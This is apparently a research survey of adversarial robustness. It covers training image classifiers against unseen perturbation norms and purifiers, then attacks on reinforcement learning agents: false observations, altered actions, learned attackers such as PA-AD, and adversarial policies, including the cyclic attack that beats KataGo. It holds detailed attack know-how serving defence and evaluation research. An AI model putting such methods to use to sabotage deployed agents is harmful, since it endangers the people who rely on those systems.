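Developers of ordinary classifiers have long used augmentation, which alters training pictures at random to help a network generalise. Kaufmann and colleagues combined ℓ∞ training with PixMix, an augmentation method that blends training pictures with intricate images such as fractals. They tested the combination on the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark.

| Training | Clean | UA2 |
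|---|---|---|
| PixMix alone, on a smaller network | 95.1 | 15.0 |
| ℓ∞ at 4/255 | 89.3 | 37.3 |
| ℓ∞ at 4/255 with PixMix | 91.4 | 45.1 |
| ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 84.3 | 41.4 |
| ℓ∞ at 8/255 with PixMix | 87.1 | 47.4 |

PixMix raised both clean accuracy and UA2, while variation regularisation lowered clean accuracy in almost every test. Augmentation without adversarial training helps far less. On ImageNet, CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, raised the UA2 of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 1.6% to 6.1%. Training with learned noise, a method designed for several ℓp attacks at once, scored 51.1% on CIFAR-10, about eleven points above ℓ∞ training in the same comparison.

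The evidence on pretraining is less clear. ConvNeXt-V2 networks scored 9.8%, 14.9% and 19.1% at three increasing sizes, while the corresponding ConvNeXt-V1 networks scored 5.1%, 9.7% and 10.6%. But V2 added both a new normalisation layer and self-supervised pretraining, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization (2025)* examines pretraining more systematically. It covers 40 pretrained networks, each adapted to six small datasets with two kinds of adversarial training and three training schedules. All training used ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, and the tests used the full AutoAttack under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, along with ordinary corruptions such as blur and snow. The ℓp tests are much stronger than the PGD attack that DINOv2 partly withstood.

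The best network, a ConvNeXt with ordinary supervised pretraining on a large labelled collection, was fully retrained for 50 epochs with TRADES and averaged about 66% over all datasets and tests. Adversarially pretrained networks took the top three places when developers trained for only five epochs or updated only the last layer, but the best of them came ninth after 50 epochs. A developer with little computing time is therefore better off starting from an adversarially pretrained network, while a developer with more time may do better with one pretrained on more images.

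The study describes all five kinds of test as unseen, but one uses the ℓ∞ attack from training and another uses unaltered pictures. Only the ℓ1, ℓ2 and corruption tests measure generalisation. The study's headline scores combine all five, so a network can raise its scores by classifying unaltered pictures more accurately, even if it generalises no better.

### Purification on unseen norms

A purifier cleans each picture before classification, so it might remove noise of any shape. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds one from models that reconstruct hidden patches of a picture. Adversarial noise makes these models reconstruct badly, so the purifier takes repeated small steps that lower the reconstruction error. The best version, which builds on a diffusion model called MaskDiT, was tuned further on ℓ∞ attacks, then tested on ℓ1 changes of up to 12 and ℓ2 changes of up to 1.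 On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 65.11% under ℓ1 attacks and 73.57% under ℓ2 attacks, compared with 44.30% and 60.80% for DiffPure, an earlier diffusion purifier.

The main attack in the paper is strong by the usual standard for purifiers. It runs 200 PGD steps, averages each gradient over 20 random draws and computes gradients through the whole purifier. The measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. Under ℓ∞, the same defence kept 85.41% accuracy against BPDA and 62.13% against the main attack.

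The unseen-norm figures are imprecise. Each test used 512 images, which alone gives a sampling error of about two points. Elsewhere the paper reports both 69.57% and 75.50% for the MaskDiT purifier with the same larger classifier under ℓ2 changes of size 1. Such variation can't explain a lead of 13 to 21 points over DiffPure, but smaller differences in the paper mean little.

The purifier's design raises a deeper doubt, because each cleaning step moves the picture by the sign of a gradient, and a sign has zero derivative almost everywhere. Even exact gradients therefore give the attacker little information about how the purifier will respond to a change. An attack that replaces the sign with a smooth function would be a fairer test. For this kind of reason, RobustBench excludes defences that optimise while classifying.

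### Updating a network when new attacks appear

None of these methods comes close to covering every attack, so Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose also judging a defence by how fast it recovers. They ask that a deployed network stay accurate on clean pictures and known attacks, keep some accuracy against a newly discovered attack, and return to the higher standard within a set time. In the full version of the problem, the defender receives only the altered pictures. In a simpler version, continual adaptive robustness, the defender learns how each new attack works and can train on it.

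Fine-tuning a network on a new attack can reduce its robustness to earlier ones. In the 2025 study, Dai and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on ℓ2 attacks and then fine-tuned it on pixel shifts, ℓ∞ attacks and recolouring in turn, for ten epochs each. Fine-tuning on pixel shifts cut its accuracy against ℓ2 attacks from 69.7% to 45.45%. Fine-tuning on ℓ∞ attacks next restored the ℓ2 accuracy but cut accuracy against pixel shifts from 54.5% to 11.17%.

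Their remedy comes from a bound on the difference between a network's losses under two attacks. Let $h(x)$ now be the network's final scores, or logits, and let $D_k(x)=\max_{x'\in C_k(x)}\|h(x')-h(x)\|_2$ be the furthest that attack $k$, with perturbation set $C_k$, can move the scores of picture $x$. For a loss that changes by at most $M_1$ per unit of change in the scores and never exceeds $M_2$, with probability at least $1-\rho$ over $n$ sampled pictures,

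$$L_1-L_2\le\frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(D_1(x_i)+D_2(x_i)\big)+M_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}.$$

If neither attack can move the scores far from their clean values, both losses must be close to the clean loss and therefore to each other. The last term accounts for sampling error and is small, about $0.014M_2$ for 10,000 images at 95% confidence. Unlike the 2022 result, this one does not require one set to contain the other.

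The usual losses do not fit the theorem's assumptions exactly. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and the error count has one but jumps at the boundary between classes. Cross-entropy with a cap would satisfy both conditions. A bigger problem is that the developer can reduce only the term for the available attack. The theorem does not guarantee that the other term will also fall, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

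Adversarial ℓ2 regularisation (ALR) adds the average of $\max_{x'\in C(x)}\|h(x')-h(x)\|_2$ to the training loss, for whichever attack the network is training on. ALR compares the network's outputs on an altered picture and the clean one, while variation regularisation compares its outputs on two altered copies. By the triangle inequality, the variation penalty is always between one and two times the ALR penalty. Estimating the ALR penalty with a single-step attack keeps the extra computation fairly low.

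The next table shows union accuracy over the attacks known at each stage. "Sampled" fine-tuning picks one known attack for each batch, as E-AT does. Hours include the initial training.

| Fine-tuning | After pixel shifts | After ℓ∞ | After recolouring | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 41.05 | 7.95 | 2.49 | 16.1 |
| Newest attack only, with ALR | 55.04 | 36.66 | 19.20 | 27.9 |
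| Sampled | 48.13 | 28.96 | 29.44 | 15.7 |
| Sampled, with ALR | 55.83 | 35.68 | 34.92 | 26.9 |
| "Max" over known attacks | 51.32 | 35.18 | 36.02 | 26.8 |

ALR greatly slows forgetting, but training on the old attacks again has a larger effect by the end. Plain "max" fine-tuning also ends with slightly better results than sampled fine-tuning with ALR for the same total time. However, before any update, the regularised network already had 48.23% accuracy against pixel shifts, an attack it had not been trained on, compared with 2.08% for the unregularised network. Its updates were also faster, taking about three hours each, compared with four to eight and a half for "max" updates.

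Training from scratch on all four attacks with "max" gave 37.44% union accuracy and took 61 hours. On CIFAR-100 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch outperformed the updated networks. The gains from ALR also vary with the order in which attacks appear, and Dai and colleagues do not determine which attack a developer should train on first. Random noise can replace the adversarial penalty in initial training, where it also improved accuracy on unseen attacks, but it often lowered union accuracy in fine-tuning.

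An update can also weaken a network against attacks that nobody has discovered yet. After its initial training, the regularised network had a union accuracy of 31.27% over all four attacks, three of them unseen. Sampled fine-tuning on pixel shifts reduced that to 15.29%, mainly because ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 34.00% to 15.36%. A defender who measured only the known attacks would have missed this drop, so evaluators should rerun the held-out attacks after every update.

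## Reinforcement learning agents with perturbed observations and actions

A classifier labels each picture separately, but a reinforcement learning agent makes a long series of decisions, and each one affects the next. At every step the agent observes the state of its environment, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and chooses an action, such as the force on each joint. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy $\pi$, which a neural network usually computes. Training adjusts the network to raise the total reward over an episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish. The value of a state $s$ is the total reward the agent can expect from there on,

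$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count a little less.

Most attack experiments use Atari games or robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where the robots earn reward mainly by moving forward. Evaluators report the average reward per episode instead of accuracy.

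### Errors that compound and adversaries that plan

A wrong label affects only one image, but a wrong action can put an agent in a state it never met in training, where its next decisions are worse even if the attack stops. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun et al., 2022) illustrates this with two agents that both walk home safely when nobody interferes, one on a route close to a bomb and the other on a route well away from it. Equally small errors can kill the first agent and barely delay the second, even if their networks are equally sensitive to changes in the input.

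The adversary can also plan over many steps. If an agent is crossing a narrow bridge, an adversary that plans ahead can make it drift slightly to the left at every step until it falls off. An adversary that considers only the current step might instead choose the false observation that changes the action most, which could make the agent stop or turn round and lose little reward.

Some steps therefore matter far more than others. Liang and colleagues measure a state's importance by the difference in value between its best and worst actions. In Pong, this difference is large when the ball is near the agent's paddle and small when it is far away. An agent that chooses the right action 99% of the time under attack may still lose every point if its mistakes happen when the ball is near its paddle.

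### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its standard form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The adversarial version adds a perturbation set $B(s)$ for every state and an adversary $\nu$ that shows the agent a false state $\nu(s)$ from that set. The true state does not change. An attacker might falsify a car's satellite positioning signal, for example, while the road stays as it was. In the notation of Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, the agent now follows the combined policy $\pi\circ\nu$, and its strongest adversary is

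$$\nu^{*}(\pi)=\arg\min_{\nu}V^{\pi\circ\nu}.$$

Finding this adversary is a reinforcement learning problem. With the victim's policy $\pi$ fixed, the attacker sees the true state $s$ and chooses a false observation $\tilde s$ from $B(s)$ as its action. The victim responds with $\pi(\tilde s)$, the environment changes state, and the attacker receives the negative of the victim's reward. PGD can find the false observation that most disturbs the current action, but it has no gradient through the environment's future behaviour. The attacker usually doesn't know the transition probabilities either, so it has to learn by trial and error which false observations reduce the victim's later rewards.

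Liang and colleagues avoid training an attacker by computing what it could do. Let $\mathcal A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$ be the set of actions into which some allowed false observation could trick the agent in state $s$. The worst-case value $\underline Q$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ then satisfies

$$\underline Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in\mathcal A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')}\underline Q(s',a')\Big].$$

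The minimum applies at every future step, so the equation accounts for an attacker that plans ahead. Nobody can compute $\mathcal A_{\mathrm{adv}}$ exactly for a large network, but interval bounds like those used for certificates give a slightly larger set that contains it. Solving the equation exactly with this larger set gives a lower bound on the agent's worst-case reward, whereas testing against any actual attacker gives an upper bound. In practice a second network estimates $\underline Q$, so the result can guide training but doesn't prove a bound. In the paper's tests, the estimate followed the trend of the measured reward under attack but on a different scale.

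The victim's problem is harder. Zhang and colleagues showed that a victim may have no single policy that is best in every state against that policy's strongest adversary. Li and colleagues prove that the ordinary optimal policy is such a policy if the false observations always come from states with the same best action as the true state. They argue that exceptions are negligible in complex tasks, which would mean that robustness need not reduce reward. Their theory assumes a finite list of actions, as in Atari games. For a robot whose joint forces vary continuously, the best action usually changes at least slightly with any change of state, so the condition is much harder to meet.

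Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, emphasise that an agent under attack no longer knows its true state. Their method assigns weights to the states that could have produced an observation $s_o$. One version gives a nearby state $s$ a weight proportional to $\exp(\mathrm{KL}(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi(s_o)))$, because an attacker gains most by hiding states in which the agent would have acted differently. Training then favours actions whose reward stays high across the likely states.

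### The ladder of attacks

Evaluators use a series of attacks on observations, roughly in order of strength:

1. Random noise within the budget.
2. Gradient attacks on a single step. In the maximal action difference attack (MAD), the attacker looks for the false observation that changes the agent's action most. In Atari games, MinBest lowers the probability of the agent's preferred action.
3. Robust Sarsa (RS), in which the attacker first learns a value function for the victim and then pushes it towards actions with low value.
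4. Learned attackers. SA-RL trains a policy that outputs false observations. PA-AD also uses reinforcement learning, but to learn which changes to the victim's policy do the most damage.

Running a weak type of attack for more steps doesn't replace testing with a stronger one. Liang and colleagues attacked agents in the Atari game RoadRunner with changes of up to 3/255 per pixel value. An agent trained with RADIAL, a defence that uses bounds on the network's output, scored 44,675 without an attack and 38,576 under ten steps of PGD. Fifty steps did not lower the robust agents' rewards any further, so PGD was strong enough by the usual convergence check. MinBest, which takes a single gradient step on a better objective, cut the same agent's score to 8,476, and PA-AD cut it to 1,290.

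### Six agents under five attacks

Liang and colleagues also compared six agents on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that observes 111 numbers, with an attack budget of 0.15. All six were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. Because training results vary so much, they picked a middling performer from 30 agents for each method. For each learned attack, they trained 100 attackers and reported the lowest reward. Each figure is an average over 50 episodes.

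| Agent | No attack | Random | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 5,076 | 5,031 | 4,777 | 3,731 | 3,188 | 1,544 |
| ATLA-PPO | 5,359 | 5,366 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 5,469 | 5,496 | 5,328 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |
| WocaR-PPO | 5,596 | 5,558 | 5,284 | 4,339 | 3,822 | 3,164 |

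All six agents earn their lowest reward under PA-AD. The undefended PPO agent loses only 7% of its reward to random noise but more than two thirds to MAD, so testing with noise alone would have made it look robust.

SA-PPO adds a training penalty when the policy's output changes between a true state and an allowed false one. Without an attack, it earned about a quarter less reward than PPO, and random noise and MAD did not lower its reward. Under PA-AD, its reward fell to −1,296, which is worse than standing still would normally earn, so an evaluation that used only random noise and MAD would have missed the failure. RADIAL-PPO, which also limits changes in the network's output, held up better but still lost about 70% of its reward under PA-AD. Keeping the output steady makes successful deceptions rarer, but it doesn't teach the agent to avoid states where a single deception is disastrous.

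ATLA-PPO trains the agent and a learned attacker in alternation. Under the SA-RL attack it earned nearly as much reward as the best agent, but under PA-AD it earned only 220. PA-ATLA-PPO uses PA-AD as the training attacker and earned 2,986 under PA-AD. WocaR-PPO trains on the worst-case value $\underline Q$ and also penalises changes in output, most heavily in important states. It earned 3,164 under PA-AD, about 57% of its reward without an attack. Its lead over PA-ATLA-PPO is small compared with the variation between episodes, but it needed 7.5 million training steps, while PA-ATLA-PPO needed 10 million.

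The two agents trained against learned attackers repeat the pattern of the image grids. ATLA's training attacker is of the SA-RL type, and on all four robots each agent did better than the other against its own kind of attacker:

| Robot | ATLA under SA-RL | PA-ATLA under SA-RL | ATLA under PA-AD | PA-ATLA under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,772 | 1,529 | 1,232 | 2,521 |
| Walker2d | 3,663 | 3,450 | 1,224 | 2,248 |
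| HalfCheetah | 5,058 | 4,872 | 2,576 | 3,840 |
| Ant | 3,765 | 3,694 | 220 | 2,986 |

The differences under SA-RL are within the noise, but those under PA-AD are large. Robustness from PA-AD training therefore carried over well to SA-RL, but robustness from SA-RL training carried over poorly to PA-AD. The PA-ATLA agent on Walker2d also learned to hop on one leg, which Liang and colleagues saw as a possible sign that it had overfit to its attacker.

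### The same defences in other papers

Li and colleagues ran the same defences against the same attacks and got a different ranking. On Ant, the worst reward over all attacks was 2,355 for SA-PPO, 2,364 for RADIAL-PPO and 1,830 for WocaR-PPO, which had previously been the best of the three. WocaR-PPO's worst reward was lower than in its own paper on all four robots. Liang and colleagues had given WocaR-PPO a memory of earlier steps, while Li and colleagues used simple networks without one. Memory may help an agent that can't trust its latest observation. In each paper the new method ranked first, and Li and colleagues' own agent, CAR-PPO, had a worst reward of 3,099 on Ant.

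Their results also show that learned attackers can fall short of the optimum. On Hopper, CAR-PPO scored 1,652 under RS but 2,430 under SA-RL and 2,640 under PA-AD. RS chooses a false observation based on the current state. A learned attacker could do the same, so a perfectly trained one would push the reward at least as low. Both learned attackers therefore left the reward well above the worst case. An evaluator should treat a failed learned attack as cautiously as a failed run of PGD, and should report the lowest reward across the whole ladder of attacks.

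Small training choices can matter as much as the choice of defence. Li and colleagues trained three versions of CAR-PPO on Walker2d that differed only in one loss coefficient. The versions' worst scores were 1,098, 4,303 and 1,362, and the main comparison uses the version that scored 4,303.

A defended agent can even do worse under attack than an undefended one. In a simulated highway task run by Belaire and colleagues, a RADIAL agent scored 28.55 without an attack and 2.42 under MAD. Undefended PPO fell from 24.8 to 13.63, though its results varied widely. Their own agent scored 23.21 under MAD. Under PA-AD, it also outscored the other agents that stay fixed after training, with 4,931 on Walker2d against 3,895 for WocaR. They trained each PA-AD attacker for only 500 episodes, so these scores may overstate the agents' robustness. A rival method, Protected, reached 5,803, but it keeps a set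 of policies and adjusts their weights against the attacker over some 800 episodes, and Belaire and colleagues object that a car cannot learn from a series of crashes.

### RoAd-RL

Research on classifiers has RobustBench to settle disagreements of this kind. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) offer a shared library for reinforcement learning that lets users combine any policy, attack, defence and measure. They tested 192 combinations on two tasks, landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and driving on a highway. They ran each combination for 600 episodes at five budgets from 0 to 0.05. The score is the area under the curve of reward against budget, divided by the same agent's area without attack or defence, so 1 means no loss.

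All the defences work at test time by altering the observation before the agent sees it. On LunarLander, an agent trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) scored 0.590 under PGD, and averaging the last three observations raised that to 0.752. Other defences did more harm than the attacks. An agent trained with a deep Q-network (DQN) scored 0.793 under FGSM with no defence. Its score fell to −0.453 when a filter clipped unusual values and to −2.018 when a detector replaced suspicious observations with earlier ones. On the highway task, averaging cut the SAC agent's score under FGSM from 1.002 to 0.541, although the attack alone had no effect. Mohan and colleagues nevertheless describe averaging as consistently strong.

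The PPO agent on LunarLander scored above 1 under attack because it was already close to a random agent, and small disturbances happened to help. The PPO agent on the highway scored exactly 1.000 with every attack and every defence, as it would if its driving didn't depend on its observations. FGSM hurt the DQN agent on LunarLander more than PGD did (0.793 against 0.848). With a classifier this would suggest a faulty attack, but here both attacks raise the loss at the current step, and a higher loss at one step doesn't necessarily mean a lower total reward.

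The benchmark covers only the second rung of the ladder. It has no learned attackers or agents with robust training, and its attacks do not adapt to the defence. An attacker who knew about the averaging could push every observation in the same direction. Three errors of $+\varepsilon$ average to $+\varepsilon$, whereas errors of $+\varepsilon$, $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$ average to $\varepsilon/3$. Until someone adds such attacks, the library can show that a defence is harmful but not that it is robust.

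### How strong the training attack should be

In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) started with an agent that already controlled HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, and trained copies of it further, each under attacks of one fixed size. Each copy became robust to attacks of about that size but was much less robust to considerably smaller or larger ones. Drawing the attack size at random during training gave broader protection, as it did for classifiers.

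They argue that no single perturbation size suits a whole episode. On open ground, an attacker can hide almost everything from the agent and the agent can still recover. On a narrow bridge, the same attack makes crossing impossible, and an agent that always fails gets no signal to learn from. The attack should lead the agent to take another route if one exists, but it has to be weaker on the bridge if that is the only way across.

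Their rule limits the attack by what it leaves achievable. Let $Q$ be the value of an action for the best policy without an attack, $Q_{\text{worst}}$ its value for the best policy under the strongest attack, and $Q_{\text{attack}}$ its value for the best policy under the attack in question. The attack is $\alpha$-reward-preserving if

$$Q_{\text{attack}}\ge Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,(Q-Q_{\text{worst}}).$$

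If an action has a value of 100 normally and −20 under the strongest attack, $\alpha=0.6$ means that the agent must still be able to achieve a value of at least 52 under the attack. A trained network estimates these values, and the attacker uses them to choose its strength at each step.

With $\alpha=0.6$, the agent earned more than agents trained at fixed or random attack sizes at every non-zero attack size tested, and it kept more of its reward when there was no attack. The main test used a single gradient step through the victim's value network, on one robot, with three training runs per setting. It therefore shows better transfer between sizes of a fairly weak attack, but provides little evidence about an attacker that plans.

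### Attacks on actions

An adversary can also perturb the agent's actions instead of its observations. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) let the adversary add a change $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$ to every action. Faulty motors and the gap between a simulator and a real robot produce similar errors without any adversary. As with observations, finding the strongest attack is itself a reinforcement learning problem. Nie and colleagues avoid training an attacker by learning a value function that assumes the worst allowed change at every future step.

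The table gives rewards on Walker2d. "Full-size random" adds $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random. The "short-sighted" attack minimises the ordinary value function, which does not account for later attacks. The "planning" attack minimises the worst-case value function.

| Training | No attack | Random | Full-size random | Short-sighted | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4,324 | 4,283 | 3,992 | 2,511 | 1,319 |
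| PPO with random action noise | 4,366 | 4,393 | 4,179 | 2,621 | 899 |
| Worst-case value (OA-PPO) | 4,705 | 4,650 | 4,538 | 3,291 | 1,936 |

Training with noise helped slightly against noise and appeared to hurt against the planning attack, although the PPO result is uncertain by several hundred points. But on Hopper and Ant, it slightly raised the reward under that attack. OA-PPO did best in every column, but it still lost 59% of its reward under the planning attack, and on Ant its reward fell from 3,135 to 523.

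Training alongside an attacker worked badly in the same study. On HalfCheetah, agents trained this way earned rewards of at most 1,461 without an attack, while an agent trained normally with TD3, another standard algorithm, earned 9,745. Under the planning attack, they earned 676, while the undefended agent earned 2,941. If an attack during training is strong enough to stop the agent from learning, the agent ends up neither capable nor robust. Reward-preserving attacks try to prevent this.

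### Transfer between kinds of adversary

A defence against false observations may do little against altered actions. Smoothing an agent's policy can shrink $\mathcal A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$, the set of actions that false observations can make it take. But an adversary who alters actions directly can always reach the whole box of size $\varepsilon$ around the chosen action, however smooth the policy is. For example, an agent that ignores its observations is immune to false ones but fully exposed to altered actions. Robustness to altered actions may not carry over to false observations either, since a tiny change in input may make a sensitive network output an action far outside the box it trained on. Avoiding dangerous states should help against both, so worst-case value training should transfer better than smoothing, though this is only a prediction.

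Attacks on the dynamics change how the environment responds, for example by making the ground more slippery. Schott and colleagues computed robust policies for such changes in a small grid world. The standard robust method avoided the path to the goal because the strongest allowed changes made every route look too dangerous, while their reward-preserving version reached the goal. They left dynamics attacks on neural network agents to future work. Pinto and colleagues (2017) connected two kinds of adversary by training agents against a learned attacker so that the agents would tolerate both disturbances and shifts in the environment.

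Perturbations can also be linked over time, so that the change at one step constrains the change at the next, as with a sensor that slowly drifts. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Liang and colleagues in which such attacks lowered the rewards of robust agents further than unlinked attacks had. If the link only adds a restriction to the usual budget, an optimal attacker without that restriction would do at least as much damage. In that case, a linked attack that does more damage than earlier unlinked attacks shows that those attacks had not found the worst case.

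Korkmaz (2023) tested whether robust training helps against changes that are not tailored to the agent, such as natural changes to the images in Atari games. Li and colleagues report that agents trained with the SA and RADIAL methods remained vulnerable to perturbation directions that do not depend on the policy. This matches early results on classifiers, where ℓ∞ training gave almost no protection against small rotations.

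Few studies test agents against both altered observations and altered actions. Liang and colleagues explain how to extend WocaR to altered actions but test it only on altered observations, while the main experiments of Nie and colleagues alter only actions. RoAd-RL includes only attacks on observations. Even within one kind of adversary, studies often don't test agents against attacks they weren't trained on. Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, trained some LunarLander agents against ℓ1 changes to their two engine controls and others against ℓ2 changes. Under attack, the ℓ1-trained agents averaged 2.39 and the ℓ2-trained ones 2.00, compared with 0.74 and 0.60 for ordinary agents, but each trained group faced only the norm it had trained on.

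With a budget of 1 in both norms, the ℓ1 set lies inside the ℓ2 set, so ℓ2 training already allowed every ℓ1 perturbation. Tan and colleagues left transfer to future work, so it remained unclear how the ℓ1-trained agents would perform under ℓ2 attack.

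## Reinforcement learning agents against trained opponents

Attacks on an agent's observations or actions assume an adversary who can tamper with its sensors or motors. Most people who share a road, a market or a game with an agent have no such access. A driver, for example, cannot add noise to an automated car's camera image, but can swerve in front of the car and make it fail. An adversarial policy is trained to make one particular victim fail, using only moves that any participant could make.

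### Training an opponent against a frozen victim

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, showed how to find such a policy. In a two-player game, the next state depends on both players' actions, and in a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss. Once the attacker freezes the victim's policy $\pi_v$, finding the best opponent is a reinforcement learning problem, as it was for false observations. The victim's responses become part of the environment, whose transition probabilities are now

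$$P_a(s'\mid s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi_v(\cdot\mid s)}\big[P(s'\mid s,a,b)\big],$$

where $a$ is the adversary's action and $b$ the victim's. The attacker never needs to see the victim's parameters. Freezing the victim is also realistic, since developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop changing it.

The victims were simulated robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play, in which each robot played against earlier versions of its opponent. That training took between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, and rewarded it only for winning.

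In one game, a runner must reach a finish line and a blocker must stop it. The blocker trained through self-play won 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to win. Gleave and colleagues tested whether the runner was reacting to what it saw by replacing its reading of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. The blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of games, but it beat the adversary 99% of the time. The adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner observed, although every observation was physically possible.

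The attack was weaker where the rules limited the adversary's movements. In a sumo match between humanoid robots, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of cases, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, fewer than the best self-play opponents did. The adversary also did much worse in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the victim observes only 15 numbers for the adversary's joint positions there, compared with 24 for humanoids. The two kinds of robot differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

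### Retraining the victim

Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against its adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But the runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. A second runner, trained against a random mixture of the two, kept more of that ability, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games against it, up from 48% before the retraining.

When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. Unlike the first adversary, they won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that retraining had protected the runner from opponents that merely confuse it, and that many more rounds might protect it from a wide range of opponents, though the evidence comes from one round in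 one game.

Like learned attacks on observations, a trained opponent can fall well short of the worst case. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) gave the adversary a bonus for steering the game into situations that its earlier versions had rarely reached. In the blocking game, the bonus raised the adversary's success rate from 59.64% to 83.91%, and the adversary learned to intercept the runner. In a penalty shootout, the bonus raised the rate from 47.02% to 56.96%.

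The 59.64% came from their own run of the older method. Gleave and colleagues had reported 86% for that method in the same game, using the best of five adversaries. Because the results differ this much, an evaluator should train several adversaries and report the strongest.

### The pass attack and the cyclic attack in Go

The robots were far less agile than people, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. The game of Go allowed a test against a very strong victim. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A connected group of stones comes off the board when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

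KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program at the time, learned by self-play. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search uses the network to look ahead, adding one future position at each step, called a visit. The network alone plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than any person.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. When a self-play program searches ahead, it can use its own network to predict its opponent's moves. The adversary had to predict KataGo's moves, so its search used KataGo's network on KataGo's turns. It started with random parameters and first played an early, weak version of KataGo.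 Each time it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or one with more search.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. The adversary claimed one corner and scattered stones through the area that KataGo would normally have won. KataGo passed too early, and the adversary ended the game by passing in reply. Under the computer rules used, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained the adversary's stones.

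Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hard-coded rule that let KataGo pass only when all its remaining moves were inside territory it could not lose. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a second adversary against the defended program, and it won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It also won 97.3% at the same visit count with the rule switched off, so its wins did not depend on the rule.

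The new adversary used a cyclic attack. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo typically predicted with over 99% confidence that it would win until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before. A person would see the danger and capture the small group inside the ring first.

This adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the adversary exploits a specific weakness in KataGo rather than playing better Go.

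The exploit sometimes worked against other superhuman Go programs too. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One member of the team, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

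### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions. This worked against the existing adversary, which by May 2023 lost all 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the patched networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still with a cyclic attack.

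Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. They report that KataGo's training on adversarial positions had cut the old adversary's win rate to 0%, and that fine-tuning the adversary restored it to 92% with 8% of the defence's compute. They give the headline 92% figure without the victim's search budget, and win rates were lower at high search. A cyclic adversary trained against the December 2023 network won 65% of games at 4,096 visits.

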